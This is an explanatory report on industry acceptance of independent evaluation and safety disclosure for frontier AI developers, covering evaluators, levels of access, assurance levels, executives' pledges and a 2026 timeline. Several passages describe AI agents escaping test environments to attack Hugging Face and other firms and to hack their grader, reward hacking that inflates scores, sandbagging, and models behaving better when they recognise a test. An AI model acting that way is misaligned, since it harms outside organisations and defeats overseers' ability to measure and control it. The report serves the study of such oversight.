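# Industry acceptance of independent evaluation and safety disclosure for frontier AI developers

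## What independent evaluation and safety disclosure involve

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Independent evaluation, which some writers call third-party assessment, is the examination of a developer's models or safety practices by people outside the company. Safety disclosure is what a developer publishes or reports about its models' risks and its tests, safeguards and incidents. The two overlap considerably, because outsiders' findings often reach the public through the developer's own documents, and checking those documents is itself a form of evaluation.

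At first, developers mostly tested their own models. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their makers hadn't expected, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The steps are voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The pledge's value depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and who can cancel the evaluation.

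### The evaluators

Few organisations do this work, and most are small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and a September 2026 profile in Business Standard put its staff at around 35. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce builds tools for monitoring agents and interpreting their inner workings, according to its funding appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*.

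Commercial firms have also become involved in evaluation. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026, and Scale AI writes tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and an American counterpart, also test models. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is in keeping with an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House's influence over it may be growing. PBS News' *AP sources*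 (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### One model, from training to release

Developers save checkpoints, or copies of a model in its current state, at intervals during training. An outsider with a series of checkpoints could see roughly when the model became able to write working attack code, or when it started cheating on its training tasks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how outsiders should audit AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers also keep research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator who examines only the flagship model can therefore misjudge the company even if the findings about that model are correct, an error they call portfolio blindness.

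The developer's staff may use Heron to write code and run experiments long before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for examining this stage because a model with unintended goals might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Outsiders have examined internal use at least once, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text those models produce before they answer.

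Once Heron is finished, outside testers get whatever time remains before the release date. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed on five business days for OpenAI's Astra and narrowed its plans to fit, but then received four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

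The developer puts safeguards around the model, such as filters that block certain requests and monitors that watch for misuse. These safeguards need their own tests, because a model with dangerous knowledge may be safe enough behind good filters, but filters can fail. After release, the developer may also loosen a filter or give Heron a new tool, changing the system the evaluators examined, possibly without telling them.

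A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic account of the risks of the developer's models and the measures against them. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Developers also keep records the public never sees, including release checklists, board minutes, logs of staff raising concerns, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. An outsider with both the public documents and the internal records could check whether Heron's release followed the published policy.

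Independent evaluation can also follow an incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a method proposed by METR in which investigators read transcripts of what the agents did, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. In October 2026 CAISSI and two US security agencies issued ten practices for incidents during training and testing. They include notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov describes all ten as voluntary.

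### Kinds of evaluation, from shallow to deep

In the shallowest kind of evaluation, the evaluator gives a finished model questions or tasks and scores its answers. Specialists call this black-box access, since the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A typical example is DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models got roughly 67% right, and models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

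A model may refuse a question it could answer, so evaluators can test its capabilities more deeply with the safeguards removed. They may ask for a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes the company's practice before it let evaluators work inside, reports that testers in cybersecurity and biosafety received models both with and without mitigations, and that several organisations could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also had biology experts try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how far its guidance would move a motivated novice towards competent work. Surveying experts for their judgment in this way captures things a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend heavily on who the experts are.

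Outsiders can also review the developer's own evidence instead of producing new evidence. OpenAI arranged this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Because a malicious user might retrain the model to be dangerous, OpenAI did so itself to see how dangerous it could become. It asked outside assessors to criticise its method, reasoning that few organisations outside the big laboratories could repeat the experiment. OpenAI says it changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons when it declined a recommendation.

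METR similarly reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version. A reviewer with this much material can catch a bad argument more easily than a false premise, because the facts still come from the company.

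In the deepest kind of evaluation, an embedded evaluator (OpenAI's term is "embedded assessor") works inside the company for a period, with access to internal systems, records and staff. In September 2026, companies pledged employee-like access, meaning access comparable to that of their own staff doing similar work. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify each of the developer's specific safety claims.

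Evaluators' depth of access can't be fully ranked on a single scale. Someone who reviews documents may know a great deal about how a company makes decisions without ever having used the model, while a tester with access to a helpful-only model may know nothing about the company.

### The assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must accept from the company without checking. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so the scheme comes in part from people who would do the auditing.

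| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can conclude | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its reasoning text; some internal documents | Standard tests and the documents supplied revealed no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; skills that take great effort to draw out; any concealment |
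| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of model internals; all mitigations removable; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | The company's tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules in the case examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size exists | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
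| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The biggest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor looks for error and carelessness and assumes that nobody is lying. From AAL-3 on, the auditor also looks for lying, so the paper proposes that someone other than the audited company fund audits at that level. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could be used, for instance, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

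They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 was feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. They counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, though they acknowledged that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

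Employee-like access doesn't correspond exactly to any level. An engineer on a safety team may see model internals and training logs, but AAL-3 requires the power to examine any decision the company makes, which few employees have.

### What a test result can establish

Suppose an evaluator reports that Heron could not carry out a certain cyberattack. The evaluator has shown only that Heron did not do so with the tools, time and prompts it had. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to be sure such a finding applies outside the setting tested. Anka Reuel, who works on AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. She also thinks that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each step.

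OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) emphasizes the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and chances to retry. It cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so such a result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

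Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after its reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and asks evaluators to check for it. It also asks them to check for refusals that hide a skill, test answers that leaked into the training data, unsolvable tasks, and sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. It wants reports to state which claim a test supports: that a model has a capability, that a safeguard holds, or that one model outperforms another.

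It is a little odd for OpenAI to write guidance for the people who evaluate its models. But much of the advice is to push models harder, and a higher score makes a model look both more impressive and more dangerous, so it's hard to say which way OpenAI's interests would bias the guidance.

Better harnesses won't solve the problem of models recognising tests. AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better during the test, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement,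 quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they think nobody is observing or controlling them.

The tests still have value despite these problems. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current AIs game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has on the safety of its models, though he finds it hard to say at any given moment whether they are sufficient. It seems that a test can show a danger exists once someone has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, and that the strength of a clean result depends on how much effort went into the test. Neither result shows whether the company will act on it.

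### Three meanings of acceptance

When a company "accepts" independent evaluation, it may be doing any of three things. It may endorse evaluation by saying that outsiders should examine its models. It may host evaluation by letting outsiders in and giving them something to examine. Or it may be bound to evaluation, meaning that someone outside the company can enforce the duty and a breach has a consequence. These can happen in any order. OpenAI has hosted outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, years before its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access, and a legislature can bind a company whose executives have not endorsed evaluation.

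A developer's support for independent evaluation can take several forms, from a public statement to a binding duty. A public statement commits the developer to nothing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it believed outside assessments "play a critical role", but it could have stopped them the next day without breaking its word. A pledge names something the company will do. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors that November fall short of this pledge. A pledge is still a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that the company can change or drop without a penalty fixed in advance, so OpenAI would face no such penalty even if he is right.

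A published policy, such as a safety framework, also lets outsiders check the company's conduct against a written text, though the company can still rewrite it.

A contract gives a second party rights, but those rights depend on the duties it sets for each side. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 mostly set duties for the evaluator, who must keep information confidential, including the terms of the agreement, and submit any publication for written approval. The excerpts do not require OpenAI to give an evaluator access to its next model. Other contracts could require more of the developer. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

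A legal duty is the clearest binding commitment. Illinois enacted something close to the law Kokotajlo wants when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, before NPR wrote in September 2026 that no such law existed. From 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A compliance audit may not involve any new testing of a model.

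## What company leaders have said about outside evaluation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Anthropic had asked the US government to make outside testing compulsory as early as June 2023. Its leaders have since come to want outsiders to see much more, and in September they decided to start without waiting for a law. Leaders of the other big developers have mostly not gone as far, and some have only said that they agree.

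### Early requests, 2023 to 2025

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* recommended mandatory external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, before any advanced system is released. Developers would also have to disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, although they could keep this from the public where it would expose trade secrets. They would register large training runs confidentially with their government before starting them. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also promised a model card, an early form of system card, with each of its own future releases.

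Anthropic attached conditions. It wanted good red-teaming services to exist before the requirement took effect, because nearly everyone who could do the work was at a private AI lab. It also thought audits should request only the information needed to verify a system's properties, since an audit could leak intellectual property to rivals or hostile states. This is close to the opposite of employee-like access, which would show evaluators many records that turn out not to matter. Part of the case for embedding evaluators is that nobody can know in advance which records will matter.

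By February 2025, more than 16 frontier companies had promised to follow published safety plans. That month, after a summit of governments and AI companies in Paris, Anthropic asked governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to "facilitate" the measurement of security risks, including by third-party evaluators. This was a weaker request than asking governments to require such measurement.

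OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025, exactly a year before Sam Altman's pledge, described outside testing as a partnership and stressed that the company's agreements with the two government institutes were voluntary. It reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker remote control of the systems the agent could reach in that session. Voluntary testing can therefore find serious problems, at least when the company wants help finding them.

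### Amodei's June 2026 essay

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency rules were no longer enough. He first defended having asked for so little. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that detailed laws written then would probably have targeted the wrong things.

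He drew this lesson partly from Anthropic's own safety framework. When a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the ones that hardly matter can end up consuming 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. A company can rewrite its own policy, but a legislature can't easily rewrite a statute. Amodei therefore preferred to make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents first, and to let legislators use that evidence to write narrower rules later. Anthropic backed three state laws on this reasoning: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. (He counts SB 315 as a transparency law, although it will also require compliance audits.)

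The June essay partly returned to an old position, since Anthropic had already asked for compulsory red teaming before release in its 2023 comment. But the essay was much more detailed, and Amodei had new evidence. He thought Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow.

He modelled the new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. Developers would also have to report safety incidents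 in these areas promptly and protect their model weights from theft.

Amodei proposed that the evaluator assess the model and that the government have the power to block or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. He limited this power to the four risks and asked for protections against political favouritism, presumably because an official could use it to punish a company he dislikes. He added that AI might eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

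All of these testing proposals were for legislators. Anthropic could have agreed with every one of them and admitted no evaluator until Congress acted.

### Hassabis's standards body, July 2026

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wanted a new body to test frontier models before release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), independent technical experts would sit on it, the leading AI firms would pay for it, and companies would submit models for up to 30 days. Hassabis modeled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Google was already discussing its newest models with the government case by case, but he doubted this could continue for long.

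Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the review would be voluntary at first and that Hassabis suggested it could become mandatory later. The tests would cover cyber and biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards, with quarterly updates. They would apply to frontier models from any country, including those whose weights anyone can download. Startups and universities would be exempt for models below the frontier.

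Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that his plan was very compatible with Amodei's ideas. Both agreed that someone outside the company should test a model before release, but Amodei wanted testing to be mandatory from the start and Hassabis didn't. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was harsher. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* as objecting that the proposed testing body would find out whether models were dangerous without any plan for what to do if they were. That seems slightly unfair, since Hassabis said the approach could be "ratcheted up", even to a coordinated slowdown. But he made this depend on how serious the situation became, and left open who would judge that.

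Altman called the plan "thoughtful". Elon Musk, who runs xAI (also called SpaceXAI), called it "a good starting point for discussions". Neither remark committed a company to submitting a model.

Google DeepMind announced a pilot of its own on 27 August, before Amodei's next essay. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the use of cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. This could make test scores more credible, but outsiders learn little from a benchmark about how the company trains its models or uses them internally.

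### "We Must Pace the Frontier", 12 September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to advance "drastically faster" that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more skilled swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

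Amodei concluded that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wanted them to keep training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted third-party evaluators to confirm that they had. He called evaluation the key step for making any agreement to slow down verifiable, because each company will want to know that the others are complying.

The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

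1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
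3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step "now", without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. The second and third steps are proposals because no company could carry them out alone.

The first step would also involve a different kind of examination from the June proposal, which concentrated on models awaiting release, much as an aircraft inspector checks a design before it carries passengers. In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's employees. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and check whether staff are following the company's rules, even if the company never releases the model.

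In an essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies' documentation, takes this as a concession that a long report may still be incomplete. It is also a good reason to want outside evaluators working inside the company.

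Anthropic gave more detail about its promise later that month, when it named Accenture as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as saying that evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", observe models during training, and speak directly to staff. The exact arrangements were "still being worked out".

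### The replies

Altman went furthest. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wrote on X that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development a great deal in recent weeks.

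Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This withdrew much of his agreement, because Amodei's complaint was about how fast companies improve their models. The Hugging Face attack also happened during testing, before any release. A company could do what Musk described, withholding products while continuing research at full speed, without addressing either problem.

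Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed outside evaluation but warned against leaving control to a few bodies. The risk is real, because so few organisations can do this work that any evaluator the companies favour could become very influential.

Other leaders rejected the idea that the industry needed to slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg implied that a collective slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said at the Dreamforce conference that a company that isn't confident in its product's safety should not release it. ITPro interpreted this as leaving responsibility with each company. Huang's rule sounds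 reasonable for most products, but it depends on the company's own confidence, and outside evaluators are meant to check whether that confidence is justified.

According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. The newspaper's response doesn't establish what Chinese developers think about allowing outside evaluation.

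### Why agreeing with the essay is not a promise

Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not specify which part of the essay he agrees with. The essay argues that AI is advancing too fast, recommends that companies slow down, proposes a plan for the whole industry, and makes a commitment on behalf of Anthropic. That commitment applies only to Anthropic, so even if Musk was sincere, his statement did not obligate xAI to do anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk outlined no policy and that even Altman's statement did not endorse the full plan.

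Altman's reply amounts to a pledge that OpenAI will bring in independent evaluators and give them employee-like access, so critics could later compare OpenAI's agreements with his words. In Outlook India's account, though, he gave no date, named no evaluator and didn't say what evaluators could publish. OpenAI could therefore delay for a long time before anyone could show that it had broken its word.

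The plan's structure makes it even easier to agree. The second step needs coordination and government help, so an executive can sincerely support it while waiting for the others to move. Executives can't use that reason to delay the first step, because Anthropic had just committed to it alone.

An endorsement may still have some value, because an executive who has publicly agreed that outsiders should examine AI companies will find it more awkward to turn them away, and journalists can quote the executive's remark back. But the executive decides how much of this pressure to tolerate.

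Some later summaries did not make clear which leaders had committed to embedded assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, says that chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting them. That is accurate for Amodei and Altman, but a reader might easily assume it includes Musk and Hassabis. Apollo Research used similar wording on 30 September, but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

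### From September to December

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later in September. They included Google, Meta and xAI, which had previously offered only praise, and Nvidia, despite Huang's remarks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* does not list Microsoft or the French developer Mistral among the signatories. The Accord's pledge of an external auditor or evaluator is looser than employee-like access, because an external auditor may never work inside the company.

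OpenAI's language then moved towards the looser promise. When it announced its four assessors on 16 November, it said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. That standard is much easier to meet than employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the work supports its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and fears that OpenAI is retreating from it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that many AI researchers also saw a gap between the arrangements and the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen the access.

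In October, Anthropic gave METR access close to the promised standard, with exceptions including customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the September plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves its successors, and a pace of development tied to safety. Anthropic had volunteered to have embedded evaluators and urged governments to require them of others. The proposed law would require them across the whole industry. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, which extends the June proposal to the period when the Hugging Face attack occurred.

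In September, Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei partly answered this objection in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

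Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to improve later ones, but InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try 14 days. The gap isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company that waits alone loses time to its competitors. It does suggest that voluntary promises are likely to be limited when keeping them puts a company at a disadvantage.

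OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have also made proposals for government action, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's as more detailed and more explicit about limits. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" to the November essay. He wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

The table sorts the main statements by what the speaker took on. A statement can fall into more than one column.

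| Date | Speaker | Praise for the idea | Promise about the speaker's own company | Request for law or a new public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anthropic | – | Model cards with all future releases | Mandatory external red teaming; disclosure of evaluations |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | – | – | Enforced transparency; government help for third-party measurement |
| June 2026 | Amodei | – | – | Mandatory third-party testing; power to block release |
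| July 2026 | Hassabis | – | – | Standards body, with review voluntary at first |
| July 2026 | Altman and Musk | Both praise Hassabis's plan | – | – |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | – | Ongoing, employee-like access for embedded evaluators | Governments should require the same of other frontier companies |
| 12 September 2026 | Altman | Agrees on pacing and on evaluators | OpenAI will adopt evaluators with employee-like access | – |
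| September 2026 | Musk | "Dario is right" | – | – |
| September 2026 | Hassabis | Supports Amodei's proposal | – | – |
| September 2026 | Six signatories of the Accord | – | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | – |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | – | Some of its researchers' internal resources for four assessors | – |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Welcomes the Accord | Trial of a 14-day wait | Five principles, including embedded evaluators |

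## Why companies accept outside evaluation

Companies that invite outside evaluation usually say they want help catching their own mistakes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency to judge one's own results too favorably. When it announced its four assessors in November 2026, it added that their public reports would give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. Altman told a conference the same day that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should also set standards voluntarily because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

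These reasons may all be sincere. But OpenAI could have worried about self-confirmation in 2023 too, so that worry doesn't explain why it made a much larger offer on one day in September 2026. Amodei's reason is at least tied to a particular time, since he thinks AI sped up that summer. The other proposed causes also imply something about when companies would act and what they would do afterwards.

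### The incidents of summer 2026

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR later reported that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself and told the police days before OpenAI realised, on 20 July, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this the next day. The agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

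More disclosures followed within two weeks. On 28 July UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation it had started three days earlier, and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another, unnamed developer. On 29 July Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that a misconfigured test had given models access to the public internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website.

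Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

The UK AISI and Irregular incidents happened during tests run by outsiders. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of such tests, rather than using the incidents as a reason to keep outsiders away. It said it wanted to preserve "the value of rigorous independent evaluation".

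The companies' statements from before the incidents were mostly as supportive of outside evaluation as their later ones, which suggests that the incidents didn't cause them to accept it. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described how outside assessors could check whether a developer's own conclusions were well supported, although it let developers choose when to bring assessors in and how thorough the assessment should be. OpenAI said on 29 May 2026 that independent evaluations play a critical role, and in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* it backed government institutes that would support "an independent assessment ecosystem". Amodei also asked for mandatory third-party testing in June, before the attack.

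After July, the offer deepened from testing models to employee-like access, though this change may already have been planned. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring, in a trial that began on 21 July. That was one day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI had probably planned the trial earlier, since a company can hardly arrange access to its internal code for two outside organisations in a day.

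The incidents therefore seem to have done more to speed up and publicize OpenAI's acceptance of embedded evaluators than to create it. Altman called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and he made his pledge less than eight weeks after disclosing it. The effect on Anthropic is harder to judge, because one of Amodei's two reasons for his September plan, the growing use of AI to build AI, would have existed without any attack.

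### Credibility, and when silence is bad news

The incidents gave outsiders new reason to doubt what developers said about their own safety. In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the now well-known argument that a company whose claims are doubted will disclose information voluntarily.

Suppose three developers have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Outsiders know the three scores but not which developer has which, so they value each silent developer at the average of those still silent. That average starts at 60, so the developer with 90 discloses its score to be valued more highly. The average of the remaining two is 45, so the developer with 60 discloses too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and outsiders can now infer its score. Economists call this process unraveling.

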